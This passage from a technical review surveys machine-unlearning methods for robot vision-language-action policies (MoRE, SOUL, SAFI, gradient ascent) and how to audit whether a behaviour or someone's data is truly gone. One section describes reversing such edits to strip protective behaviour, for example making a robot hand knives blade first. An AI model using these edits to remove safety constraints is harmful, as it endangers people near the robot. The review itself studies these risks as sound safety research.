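$$\mathcal L = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{desired}}\left[\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}\right]}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{undesired}}\Bigl[-\log \sum_{m\in S} q(m)\Bigr]}_{\text{redirect}}$$

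Here $\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}$ is the usual imitation error, $S$ is the set of acceptable modes, $q(m)$ is the classifier's probability for mode $m$, and $\gamma$ balances the two parts. The retain part uses handle-first examples to keep the handover skill intact. The redirect part uses blade-first examples and changes the policy until the classifier predicts "handle first". If the classifier's probability for that mode is 20%, the redirect error is 1.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. The error approaches zero as the policy moves into the acceptable mode, so it has a natural end point, unlike the error in gradient ascent.

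The timing of the correction also matters. Just after the robot picks up the knife, it can still turn the blade either way, but once the blade points at the person, a sudden correction may only spoil the movement. MoRE therefore applies the redirect part only to moments when the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below 50%, a sign that the policy hasn't yet committed to it. Removing this restriction lowered success from 80.7% to 72.7% in a simulated task where the robot pushes an object around a wall.

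The developer discards the classifier after fewer than 500 update steps, and the edited policy runs as fast as before. MoRE doesn't need the original demonstrations, since it can use labelled rollouts of the policy itself. On PushT, the share of rollouts that finished in the desired mode rose from 50.0% to 98.3% with examples from the original data, and from 48.0% to 88.0% with labelled rollouts.

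Both parts of the objective are necessary. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The original policy always reached the goal but took the requested side half the time.

| Training | Reached the goal | Reached it by the requested side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Retain part only | 100.0% | 49.0% |
| Redirect part only | 53.0% | 27.0% |
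| Both | 84.7% | 84.3% |

Further training on good examples did not change the robot's preference for the unwanted route. The full method almost eliminated that route, but about 15% of rollouts now failed altogether, up from none.

On π0.5, MoRE raised success on the wall task from 41.0% to 72.0%, compared with 82.0% for a policy trained only on the desired demonstrations. The gap was larger when the edit had to single out one of four routes, with 59.0% success for MoRE and 80.5% for the retrained policy. With a smaller policy, MoRE matched or nearly matched retraining on three of four simulated tasks. This may be because the smaller policy's classifier takes the predicted movement as input, whereas π0.5's classifier takes an internal summary. Training can change that summary enough to produce the desired classifier output without changing the arm's movement as much.

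Unsafe behaviour can remain after an edit. In the knife handover on a real arm, the edited π0.5 completed 15 of 20 handovers, 12 handle first and three blade first. With only 20 attempts, the true rate of blade-first handovers could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Wang and colleagues also ran the edit in the opposite direction and got 16 blade-first handovers in 20 attempts, so someone with access to the weights could use the same method to make a robot more dangerous. They describe MoRE as a way to control modes, not as a certified safety layer.

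Li and colleagues used a simpler form of redirection on their cup-carrying task. They took 770 camera frames from around the point where the faulty recordings depart from the correct ones. For each frame, they found a suitable movement in the correct recordings and trained the policy towards it. This edit repaired the robot's behaviour but left the deleted recordings detectable. Redirection is therefore better suited to stopping a behaviour than to removing someone's data.

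It also requires an acceptable alternative that the policy can already perform. If every demonstration showed the knife blade-first, the retain set would be empty and the classifier would have no second mode to recognise. The developer would have to record handle-first demonstrations before removing the behaviour.

### Suppressing the features behind a false belief

Some unwanted behaviours leave a recognisable pattern inside the network, and an edit can target that pattern. SOUL, a method Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, does this for a fault they call state hallucination, in which a policy continues as if it had reached a physical state that it hasn't. They distinguish three forms. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes without touching the object. In a transport hallucination, the closed, empty gripper moves to the destination. In a place hallucination, it opens there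 with nothing to release. A grasp that touches the object but slips counts as an ordinary failure, not a hallucination.

SOUL uses a sparse autoencoder to find the pattern. A VLA represents each image patch as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning because many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a small selection of features. SOUL's has 4,096 features and uses at most 100 at a time, so researchers can see when each feature turns on and compare that with what the robot is doing.

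Lee and colleagues sorted rollouts into failures with a hallucination, other failures and clean successes, meaning successes without any hallucination. They tracked each feature separately in different regions of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and recorded its peak in every rollout. If $H$, $N$ and $C$ are the average peaks in those three groups of rollouts, their score for choosing features to suppress simplifies to

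$$s = 2.5\,H - N - 1.5\,C$$

A feature with averages of 4, 2 and 1 scores 6.5. A feature that responds equally to every kind of failure, with averages of 4, 4 and 1, scores only 4.5, and one that is always equally active scores 0. Lee and colleagues select the five highest-scoring combinations of feature and region as the forget targets $\mathcal F$. Another five, which are most strongly associated with clean success, become the retain targets $\mathcal R$. They then train LoRA adapters on

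$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\text{halluc.}}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{\mathcal F} z^2\Bigr] - \lambda_r\,\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{\mathcal R} z\Bigr]$$

where $z$ is a feature's activation in its region. The first part pushes the forget features towards zero in rollouts that failed with a hallucination, and the second strengthens the retain features in clean successes. The autoencoder stays frozen and only measures the features, so it isn't needed once training ends.

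Neither part of the objective specifies a movement, so the arm behaves differently only because later layers receive different signals. The objective also doesn't directly hold the policy to its previous behaviour on other tasks. Lee and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks, so the effect on skills such as wiping or pouring is unknown.

On those tasks, the edit reduced hallucinations and raised success. OpenVLA ran on LIBERO-Plus and π0.5 on RoboCasa.

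| Share of simulated rollouts | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hallucination | 70.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| Task success | 26.0% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 54.3% |
| Clean success | 16.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% | 52.4% |

All three forms of hallucination became less common in OpenVLA after the edit: grasp hallucinations fell from 70% to 44% of rollouts, transport hallucinations from 38% to 20%, and place hallucinations from 16% to 6%. These percentages are all even, which would fit 50 rollouts per policy. With that many rollouts, each figure would have a standard error of up to seven points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

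The edit also made some good behaviour worse. On average, 89% of the task attempts and individual steps that had gone well before the edit still went well afterwards, while 40% of failed attempts became successes.

Lee and colleagues ran 50 rollouts on a real robot arm across both models. Clean success rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and failures with a hallucination fell by 22. They had to mark the image regions by hand for this test, whereas a simulator supplies them automatically.

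#### Do the features cause the fault?

SOUL selects features that accompany hallucinations, which doesn't prove that the features cause them. The best evidence that they do is that suppressing them without the retain part of the method lowered the average hallucination rate from 55.0% to 36.8%. The full method lowered it to 33.5%, so suppression accounts for most of the effect. When Lee and colleagues chose features by their average activity over the whole image instead of tracking regions, the rate fell only to 45.8%.

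Other experiments show directly that internal activations can override camera input. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations as it controlled a real arm, then moved the block by 10 to 15 cm and inserted the recorded activations. In all 50 rollouts, the gripper closed at the block's original position. It picked up a different block if one was there and otherwise closed on air, much like a grasp hallucination.

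Most earlier research of this kind changed activations only while the robot was running, which requires extra software at every step. It also showed that editing features can be risky. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that changing individual features linked to events such as a grasp measurably lowered OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, the vision-language part barely responded to such changes, while the action expert stopped working after almost any of them. Features that are safe to suppress in one model or part of a model may therefore be essential in another.

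An autoencoder can also miss information that the policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one middle layer of OpenVLA with the autoencoder's reconstruction, task success fell from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation. π0.5 still succeeded in more than 95% of rollouts after the same kind of replacement. SOUL avoids this problem because it never inserts a reconstruction into the policy. But if the small part that an autoencoder misses can contain so much information, a feature value of zero doesn't prove that the signal it represents is gone.

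Lee and colleagues compared SOUL only with gradient ascent, which performed worse than leaving the policy alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same successful rollouts would have been a more informative comparison, because SOUL's gains could come partly from extra training on scenes like those in the test. Li and colleagues included such a control. After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct recordings, with no unlearning step, π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts on the real arm.

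## What does the robot do in place of the removed behaviour?

A chatbot can decline a request in words, but a policy controlling a robot has to send a command at every step. If it no longer makes one movement, it must make another or hold its position. Most forgetting objectives specify only what the policy should stop doing. In experiments, what the policy did instead has ranged from making almost the same movement to dropping a bottle. Teaching the policy a specific replacement has worked better, but someone first has to find a safe one.

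### Why declining is harder for a robot

Demonstrations contain almost no examples of doing nothing. Each one starts with an instruction and ends when the robot finishes the task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* notes that some developers also remove the steps in which the arm stands still. The researchers gave six fine-tuned policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. Every policy started moving in every episode, and five of the six completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

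They then fine-tuned one model, GR00T, to hold still when the instruction was blank or meaningless. It no longer completed tasks when given such instructions, but only one of three training runs reliably kept the arm in place. The fine-tuned policies still started moving when the instruction described something impossible.

Some developers give the model a way to reject an instruction. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds a token for this purpose. In one example, the instruction referred to an orange block that was not there. RationalVLA produced the rejection token immediately, while RoboFlamingo, an earlier VLA, put a red block in the cabinet and continued until time ran out after 76 seconds. Other software must still turn the rejection into a command for the motors.

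That command has to include the gripper, for which "no movement" can mean staying open or staying closed. In HazardArena, Chen and colleagues implemented refusal as zero motion, with the option of opening the gripper. Opening the gripper drops whatever it is holding, such as a bottle, but keeping it closed can also be dangerous, for example if the arm freezes while holding an aerosol can above a hot hob. The HazardArena safeguard acts mainly before the robot commits to the dangerous part of a movement, because stopping the movement later can be physically unstable.

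### An example with three action bins

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer wants to stop an arm from pushing a cup towards someone's hand. For the next forward movement, the policy gives a probability of 0.90 to bin 192, which moves the arm 1 cm forward. It gives 0.08 to bin 193, which moves it 0.16 mm further, and 0.02 to bin 128, which leaves it almost still.

Repeated gradient ascent on bin 192, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, gives these probabilities:

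| Updates | Bin 192 (1 cm forward) | Bin 193 (0.16 mm further) | Bin 128 (almost still) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 7 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The edit has almost eliminated the unwanted token, bin 192, but the arm still moves towards the hand, very slightly faster than before. Staying still is now less likely than it was before the edit. If the update had deleted bin 192 and kept the ratio between the other two bins, the probability of staying still would have been 20%.

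*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this shift towards the most likely alternative the squeezing effect. In a simplified model, the effect gets stronger once the unwanted output is rare, so continuing gradient ascent past that point is especially harmful. The analysis is of language models, but VLAs with action tokens choose their outputs in the same way.

This edit would look like a complete success if judged by token accuracy. Ranjan and Polyzou count a prediction as correct only if the most probable token matches the recorded one. By this measure, accuracy in the example falls from 100% to zero at the seventh update, although the movement changes by only 0.16 mm. In their Open X-Embodiment test of OpenVLA, accuracy on the forget set fell by 89 percentage points after gradient ascent and by 88 after VLA-Forget. These figures don't show how many of the changed tokens made a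 practical difference to the arm's movement.

The result is different for the gripper, because policies mostly use two of its settings, open and closed. Making "closed" less likely makes "open" more likely, so a robot carrying a bottle may drop it.

Some VLAs output continuous numbers, so they have no list of alternative tokens. Gradient ascent keeps pushing their predicted movement away from the recorded one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to OpenVLA-OFT in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, and the commands reached the controller's limits in every simulated LIBERO episode.

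### What gradient ascent did to robot policies

Gradient ascent has severely damaged most of the VLAs researchers have tested it on. In the table, unwanted behaviour means state hallucinations in the first two rows and safety violations in the others. Lee and colleagues ran the first two tests and compared the result with the unedited policy. Ranjan and Polyzou ran the other three but did not publish results for the unedited policy, so those rows compare gradient ascent with VLA-Forget.

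| Policy and test | Comparison policy | Success: comparison | Success: ascent | Unwanted behaviour: comparison | Unwanted behaviour: ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Unedited | 26.0% | 0% | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Unedited | 41.9% | 4.8% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| OpenVLA, Open X-Embodiment | VLA-Forget | 78% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, PushT | VLA-Forget | 69% | 22% | 4% | 3% |
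| π0-FAST, Open X-Embodiment | VLA-Forget | 75% | 38% | 6% | 6% |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent made the targeted fault more common. A likely reason is that the failed rollouts in the forget set also contained useful movements, such as reaching for the object. Unlearning these would make the policy reach less accurately, so it would close its gripper on air more often.

Li and colleagues compared 14 methods on a simulated task in which a small policy picks up a can. Its training data contained 240 demonstrations, 60 of them deliberately flawed. They scored each edit by the share of the gap in success between the original and the retrained policy that it closed:

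$$R = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{retrained}} - s_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $s$ is the success rate in closed-loop rollouts. A score of 100% matches retraining, and a negative score means the edit made the policy worse. Li and colleagues say that 13 of the 14 methods cut success by 68% to 101%. These are percentages of the gap between the original and retrained policies' success rates, not of the success rate itself. If the original policy succeeded in 40% of rollouts and the retrained one in 70%, a score of −100% would mean the edited policy succeeded in 10%.

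The detailed results vary more than the summary suggests. Nine methods scored between −68% and −101%. The control, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, scored −3.5%. Three methods from an earlier batch, including gradient ascent, scored between −46% and −130%.

Only Li and colleagues' own redirection method improved the policy, with scores from 12% to 33%. They then tuned the other methods' settings and added a penalty for moving far from the original policy, but the best of them, a version of NPO, still scored −31% and succeeded in 16.8% of rollouts. The comparison covers only one task and a small policy, so it doesn't establish how the methods would rank on a VLA.

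Gradient ascent doesn't always reduce success. In Li and colleagues' PushT experiment, strong gradient ascent raised the success of three separately trained policies by 2.4 to 11.6 percentage points, even though their error on the retain set rose by 34% to 69%. The researchers attribute the gain to the edit damaging the faulty habit more than the useful skill, but they still considered the edited policies unfit for deployment.

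### How a disabled robot can score well on safety

A robot that can barely perform a task also has fewer chances to commit certain violations. Ranjan and Polyzou count a violation when the robot carries out a forbidden action, moves towards the wrong object or continues a movement that the instruction should have blocked. These all require some control over the arm. On Open X-Embodiment, gradient ascent therefore matched VLA-Forget's 5% violation rate while completing about half as many tasks.

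In Lee and colleagues' experiments, OpenVLA's place hallucinations, in which an empty gripper opens at the destination, fell from 16% of rollouts to zero after gradient ascent. But grasp hallucinations rose from 70% to 84%, and the policy never completed a task. A developer who looked only at place hallucinations would conclude that the edit had fixed them.

Choosing the policy with the fewest violations can favour a more damaged one. When Ranjan and Polyzou removed the retain term from VLA-Forget, violations fell from 5% to 4%, but success fell from 78% to 64%. Their violation measure may also miss some kinds of harm. A robot that can no longer do a forbidden task can still knock over a glass. In Fan and colleagues' tests, failed rollouts broke a physical limit far more often than successful ones.

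### Stopping a task that has already begun

An edited policy that no longer starts a forbidden task may still finish it if the robot is already halfway through. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation by letting the original policy begin a forbidden task and then switching to an edited one. Some edited policies did not turn on a stove from the usual starting position but did so in every episode when they took over midway. This could matter in practice if a person changes the instruction partway through or puts an object into the gripper.

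The table gives averages over three groups of LIBERO tasks. Physical incidents include drops. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of forbidden tasks. Refusal training teaches the arm to return to its home position, and SAFI, Liu and colleagues' own method, teaches it to hold still.

| Policy after takeover | Completed the forbidden task | Physical incident | Commands at the controller's limits |
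|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% |
| VLA-Forget, adapted | 30.9% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent prevented most forbidden completions, but physical incidents became slightly more common. In one task, some edited policies never put a wine bottle on its rack because they dropped it on the way. Counting only completed tasks gives dropping the bottle the same score as keeping hold of it.

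The VLA-Forget result comes from a version that Liu and colleagues rewrote for OpenVLA-OFT's continuous outputs, so it may understate how well the original method stops tasks. Ranjan and Polyzou also did not design VLA-Forget for takeovers.

### Damage to other skills

An edit can change the policy's behaviour in situations outside the forget set. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the effect on another situation depends partly on how similar it is to the forgotten one. A robot that unlearns handing over a knife blade first is therefore most likely to lose related skills, such as handing it over handle first. On Open X-Embodiment, gradient ascent lowered OpenVLA's token accuracy on the retain set by 45 percentage points, more than twice as much as VLA-Forget did.

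Protective behaviour may be among the skills that an edit damages. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning can interfere with a model's other safety measures. Their review draws mainly on language models, but the same problem is plausible in a robot. A robot must recognise a person's hand both to reach for it and to slow down near it. If an edit weakens that recognition, the robot may stop reaching for hands but hit them by accident. The published tests of VLA-Forget, MoRE and SOUL do not check separately for this kind of loss.

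### Retain terms and better replacements

Defenders of unlearning can reply that plain gradient ascent is crude, and that a retain term prevents much of the damage. Liu and colleagues' tests partly support them. Policies edited with gradient ascent alone completed none of the permitted tasks. Adding a retain term, which trained the policies to imitate those tasks, raised success to 34% in one group and 42% in another.

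But the retain term did not give the robot a good alternative to the forbidden task. Commands still reached the controller's limits in 99.4% of takeover episodes with the retain term added, and physical incidents rose from 16.3% with gradient ascent alone to 27.5%. A retain set specifies what to do in permitted tasks and protects only the skills its examples represent.

Redirection gives the policy a target behaviour. In a simulated task where a robot pushes an object around a wall, Wang and colleagues compared MoRE with a method that learns from pairs of good and bad attempts. The paired method made the robot favour the requested side, but the share of rollouts that completed the task, using either side, fell from 74% to 53%. With MoRE, that share rose to 80.7%, and all the successful rollouts used the requested side.

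Allowing several acceptable replacements may make redirection easier. With π0.5, the gap between MoRE and a retrained policy was 21.5 percentage points when only one of four routes was acceptable, 2 points when two were, and 2.5 points when three were. This is a reason for developers not to prescribe one exact movement when several would be safe.

For some requests, there are too few moments when redirection could still change the outcome. Li and colleagues found this in a PushT experiment with 80 mirrored demonstrations, which aimed for the wrong place throughout. Only 3.65% of the editable frames combined a familiar situation with a faulty movement. This was below the 5% minimum they had set in advance, so they did not attempt the edit.

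If no other way of doing the task is acceptable, the robot may be able to hold still. SAFI replaces the movements in demonstrations of the forbidden task with a command to keep the arm where it is and the gripper in its current state. It then trains the policy on

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\text{forbidden}}\,\lvert \hat A-\bar A\rvert + \mathbb E_{\text{permitted}}\,\lvert \hat A-A\rvert$$

where $\hat A$ is the predicted sequence of movements, $A$ the recorded one and $\bar A$ the holding command. The bars stand for the average absolute difference. Because the forbidden demonstrations include their middle stages, the policy also learns to hold still when it takes over partway through.

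Both parts of the objective were necessary. The policy still completed nearly every forbidden task after a takeover when the holding examples were left out, and it could no longer do any permitted task without the permitted examples. With the full method, it succeeded at permitted tasks 96.9% and 93.1% of the time in two groups of tasks, compared with 99.2% and 94.2% before the edit.

There were no physical incidents partly because Liu and colleagues first checked whether a scripted hold would be safe and excluded tasks where it was not. They also tested SAFI only in simulation, with one forbidden task per edit on LIBERO. The method is closer to teaching a refusal than to erasing what the policy learned, and it does not solve the problem of what a robot should do when it is holding something over a hot hob.

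### Repeated edits

A robot in use for years may need many edits, and small losses could add up. SOUL preserved an average of 89% of the behaviour that had worked before the edit. If every edit did the same and the losses were independent, 70% would remain after three edits and 31% after ten. This is only an illustration, because edits can affect the same skills and can also correct failures. Ranjan and Polyzou list this problem among VLA-Forget's limitations and warn that repeated requests could gradually weaken the policy's control of the arm and its ability to connect instructions with what the camera shows.

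A developer could avoid stacking edits by returning to the original weights and applying all the requests together. But they would have to keep the original policy and every forget set, which conflicts with the purpose of a privacy request. If the unwanted data was used only in fine-tuning, retraining the adapter from the same base avoids this conflict.

### Removing safety constraints on purpose

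The same methods can remove protective behaviour. If someone fills the forget set with examples of a robot stopping for a hand, the edit will make stopping less likely. Wang and colleagues' reversed edit made a real robot hand over knives mostly blade first. Ranjan and Polyzou acknowledge that people could misuse unlearning to remove protective behaviour, and they recommend human oversight, tests on safety-critical tasks and a way to undo each edit.

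Anyone who can edit the weights could also fine-tune the policy on dangerous demonstrations, so unlearning may not add much to what an attacker can do. But it could make an attack easier, because MoRE can use the policy's own rollouts instead of new recordings. A company that hosts a model can test customers' edits before running them on robots, but it can't check edits to weights that people have downloaded.

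A legitimate deletion request could have a similar effect by accident. If the operators who kept the arm well away from people withdraw their recordings, even a policy retrained from scratch without them may move the arm closer to people. The developer would need new demonstrations of the careful behaviour from people who agree to their use.

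## How can one tell whether a behaviour is gone?

To check an edit, a developer can compare the edited policy's behaviour with that of a policy retrained without the forget set, or test whether an auditor can still detect the deleted recordings. An edit can pass one check and fail the other, and neither proves that a behaviour is gone. Ordinary testing reveals little about rare behaviours. A robot would have to complete about 3,000 attempts without a violation to show that violations happen in fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

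Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose study of August 2026 applied both checks to the same robot policies.

### The cup-carrying experiment

Li and colleagues recorded 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target. In 100, the arm puts the cup down correctly. In the other 30, it lets go at the wrong point and knocks over the target object. The team made the faulty recordings on purpose, so they knew which ones the deletion request should cover.

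They trained three types of policy on all 130 recordings. ACT, a small policy that plans 50 steps at a time, and Diffusion Policy both learned the task from scratch. They trained only a LoRA adapter for π0.5, which has about three billion parameters. They report real-robot results only for ACT and π0.5.

The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded on the real arm. Every version started from the same 20 cup positions.

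| Version | How the team made it | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trained on the 100 correct recordings only | 20 | 19 |
| Redirected | Edited towards correct movements near the point where the faulty recordings go wrong | 18 | 17 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained further on the correct recordings, with no unlearning step | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | Edited to raise the error on the faulty recordings | 7 | 8 |
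| Unedited | Trained on all 130 recordings | 5 | 2 |

The scorers watched shuffled videos without knowing which policy was controlling the robot. Their labels matched the notes taken during the trials for 199 of 200 attempts.

The redirected ACT policy failed at two of the 20 positions, while the retrained one succeeded at all 20. McNemar's test, which considers only the positions where the two policies' results differ, gives p = 0.50, so a difference this large could easily be chance. That doesn't show that the policies are equally good, because the redirected policy would have had to fail at six positions before the p-value fell below 0.05.

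Reliably detecting a difference in success rates can take many attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, calculates that detecting a 20-percentage-point difference takes 57 matched pairs of attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts per policy.

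The types of failure are more informative than the totals. Of the unedited π0.5's 18 failures, 17 were the swaying and knocking it had learned from the faulty recordings. The redirected π0.5 failed three times, each time by dropping the cup short of the target. After gradient ascent, 9 of the 12 failures were still swaying and knocking. Redirection therefore seems to have suppressed the fault itself, whereas gradient ascent left much of it in place.

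A policy can succeed at its task and still be influenced by the deleted recordings. When the retrained π0.5 grasped the cup, the angle of the arm's base typically varied by only 0.8° between attempts. It varied by 5.9° for the unedited policy and by 5.8° to 8.8° for the edited and fine-tuned versions. These versions put the cup in the right place, but they still picked it up like a policy trained on all 130 recordings.

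### Does the edited policy move like a retrained one?

Researchers usually compare an edited model with a retrained one by looking at their weights, outputs, confidence or task performance, according to *SMI* (2026), a paper on auditing unlearning. Li and colleagues gave the edited and retrained policies the same recorded camera images and measured how far apart their planned joint movements were.

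An edited policy can't be expected to match a retrained one exactly, because training is partly random. Two policies trained on the same 100 recordings with different random seeds start from different weights, see the data in a different order and end up moving slightly differently. Li and colleagues therefore retrained ACT several times and measured how much the retrained policies differed from one another, which they call the floor. An edited policy at the floor is as close to a retrained policy as retrained policies are to each other.

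The share of the gap that an edit closes is

$$C = \frac{d_{\text{unedited}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{unedited}} - d_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $d$ is the average difference from a retrained policy. Around the point where the faulty recordings go wrong, the unedited ACT policy differed by 3.99 units, the redirected one by 3.45 and the retrained policies from one another by 1.81. Redirection therefore closed 0.54 of a gap of 2.18, or about 25%. Fine-tuning closed less than 4%. After 200 steps of gradient ascent the difference had grown to 5.25, so that edit moved the policy further from the reference than it was at the start.

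The result depends heavily on which steps the comparison covers. ACT plans 50 steps but carries out only 25 before it plans again. The edit closes 25% of the gap over the steps ACT carries out and 75% over the whole plan.

The result also depends on which part of the recording is compared. Near the end of the task, retrained policies differed from one another by 7.27 units, four times as much as around the faulty release. Li and colleagues found that averaging over whole recordings would have made the best redirected policy look as good as a retrained one.

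When a robot learns from several people in turn, the reference can be wrong, because retraining on pooled corrections loses the order of training. In Pathak and Krishna's simulated delivery task, a policy retrained this way was 1.3 times as far from the correct reference as training noise alone would explain.

### Can an auditor still detect the deleted recordings?

The auditor runs a membership inference test. Li and colleagues compared each policy's error on the 30 deleted recordings with its error on 10 similar recordings that were never in the training data.

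The redirected ACT policy had an AUC of 1.000, the same as the unedited policy. The retrained policies averaged 0.639, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though they had never trained on the 30 recordings. This is likely due to the small sample, because scores between 0.24 and 0.76 were normal when the researchers randomly regrouped the recordings. An auditor who expected exactly 0.5 could have wrongly concluded that a properly retrained policy had trained on the recordings. The auditor, like the developer, therefore needs several retrained policies for comparison.

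#### Why a ranking can miss an edit that goes too far

The AUC depends only on how the recordings rank by error, not on how large the errors are. Suppose a retrained policy has errors of 4 and 6 on two deleted recordings and the same errors on two unseen ones. Its AUC is 0.5. If an edit damages a policy so badly that the errors in both pairs are 12 and 18, the AUC is still 0.5 because the ranking is the same. No retrained policy would perform so poorly, so an auditor who knew how retrained policies normally behave could tell that someone had tampered with this one.

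Li and colleagues therefore also divided each policy's average error on the deleted recordings by the retrained policies' error on them. A ratio of 1 is normal. A lower ratio means the policy still fits the deleted recordings too well, and a higher one means the edit has overshot. These are the results for ACT:

| Version | AUC | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.639 | 1 |
| Unedited | 1.000 | 0.22 |
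| Redirected | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 0.940 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 300 steps | 0.557 | 1.59 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 0.533 | 1.83 |

Gradient ascent looks successful from 200 steps onward if judged by AUC alone, but the error ratio is clearly too low at 200 steps and far too high at 300. By 300 steps, the policy's movements have also become less like those of a retrained policy.

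For the forgetting score in VLA-Forget, Ranjan and Polyzou treat higher error on the forget set as better, with no upper limit. Unless the edited model is compared with one retrained without that data, nobody can tell whether a high score means the edit raised the error to the right level or well past it.

A policy's error may also rise with little or no change in its movements or in the membership evidence. In Diffusion Policy, gradient ascent closed 32 times as much of the gap in error as fine-tuning did, but the policy's movements did not change measurably. Li and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on three policies for PushT, a simulated block-pushing task. They had predicted in writing that it would erase the membership evidence. The error on the forget set rose by 40% to 78%, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.003.

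#### Why one trained policy is not enough

Gradient ascent gave very different results depending on the starting policy. Li and colleagues trained the unedited ACT policy with three different seeds and applied the same edit to each resulting policy. The final error ratios were 1.83, 0.91 and 1.19, and the AUCs were 0.533, 0.913 and 0.863. Someone who tested only one of these policies could have concluded either that the recordings were undetectable or that they were easy to find. Redirection was more consistent, with an AUC of 1.000 for all three policies.

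Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain why repeating an edit on one model doesn't solve this. If researchers train $I$ models and edit each one $J$ times, the variance of their average result is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

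where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the original training and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the edit. More edits per model reduce only the part due to the edit.

Lanyon and colleagues used image classifiers trained with 75 seeds to measure how much unlearning results vary between trained models and between repeated edits of the same model. With SSD, one of the methods VLA-Forget was compared with, accuracy on the forgotten class typically varied by about 21 percentage points between models, but repeating the edit on the same model gave exactly the same result every time. In tests with *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on image models, the result from a single seed could also be tens of points away from the ten-seed average.

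Ranjan and Polyzou started every method in the VLA-Forget experiments from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the one to three points of variation they report come from the edits alone. The published experiments don't show how much the results would change with a different copy of OpenVLA.

### Why a repaired policy can still reveal the recordings

Most of a faulty recording shows ordinary behaviour, such as reaching for the cup and lifting it. The section where the arm begins to go wrong makes up only 8.6% of the frames. Redirection changed the ACT policy mainly in that section, where the error ratio rose from 0.26 to 1.07, close to normal. In the last part of the recordings (37% of the frames), the ratio rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The membership test averages over the whole recording, so the local repair hardly affects its result.

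A local repair is enough for an owner who only wants the robot to stop knocking things over, but not for someone who has withdrawn consent, because their kitchen may be in the background of every frame.

Conversely, a policy can keep someone's influence without a detectable trace of their recordings. In Pathak and Krishna's delivery task, a membership test scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for every policy, including the one from which nobody had yet been removed. That policy had trained on all the users' corrections and still followed their preferences, so the test missed influence that was visible in the behaviour of these small policies.

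Averages can also hide individual records. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that an edited model can match a retrained model's overall accuracy and still treat particular examples differently. If 30 recordings came from 30 people, the average could be acceptable even though one person's recording remained easy to detect.

### A joint test against 19 retrained policies

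*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes the usual goal of unlearning as making edited models indistinguishable from models retrained without the deleted data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) reports that judges in the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tested this by comparing the outputs of many edited and retrained models on each deleted example.

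Li and colleagues built a version of this test for ACT that covers both behaviour and evidence. They retrained the policy 19 times on the 100 correct recordings, changing only the seed, and took three measurements of every policy:

1. how far its movements were from those of the retrained policies around the faulty release;
2. how far its error ratio was from 1, in either direction;
3. how far its AUC was from 0.639.

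They then gave each policy a score for how unusual it was. The score is the largest of its three deviations from the retrained policies, after scaling each measurement by how much the retrained policies normally vary. The p-value for an edited policy is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of retrained policies at least as unusual}}{K + 1}$$

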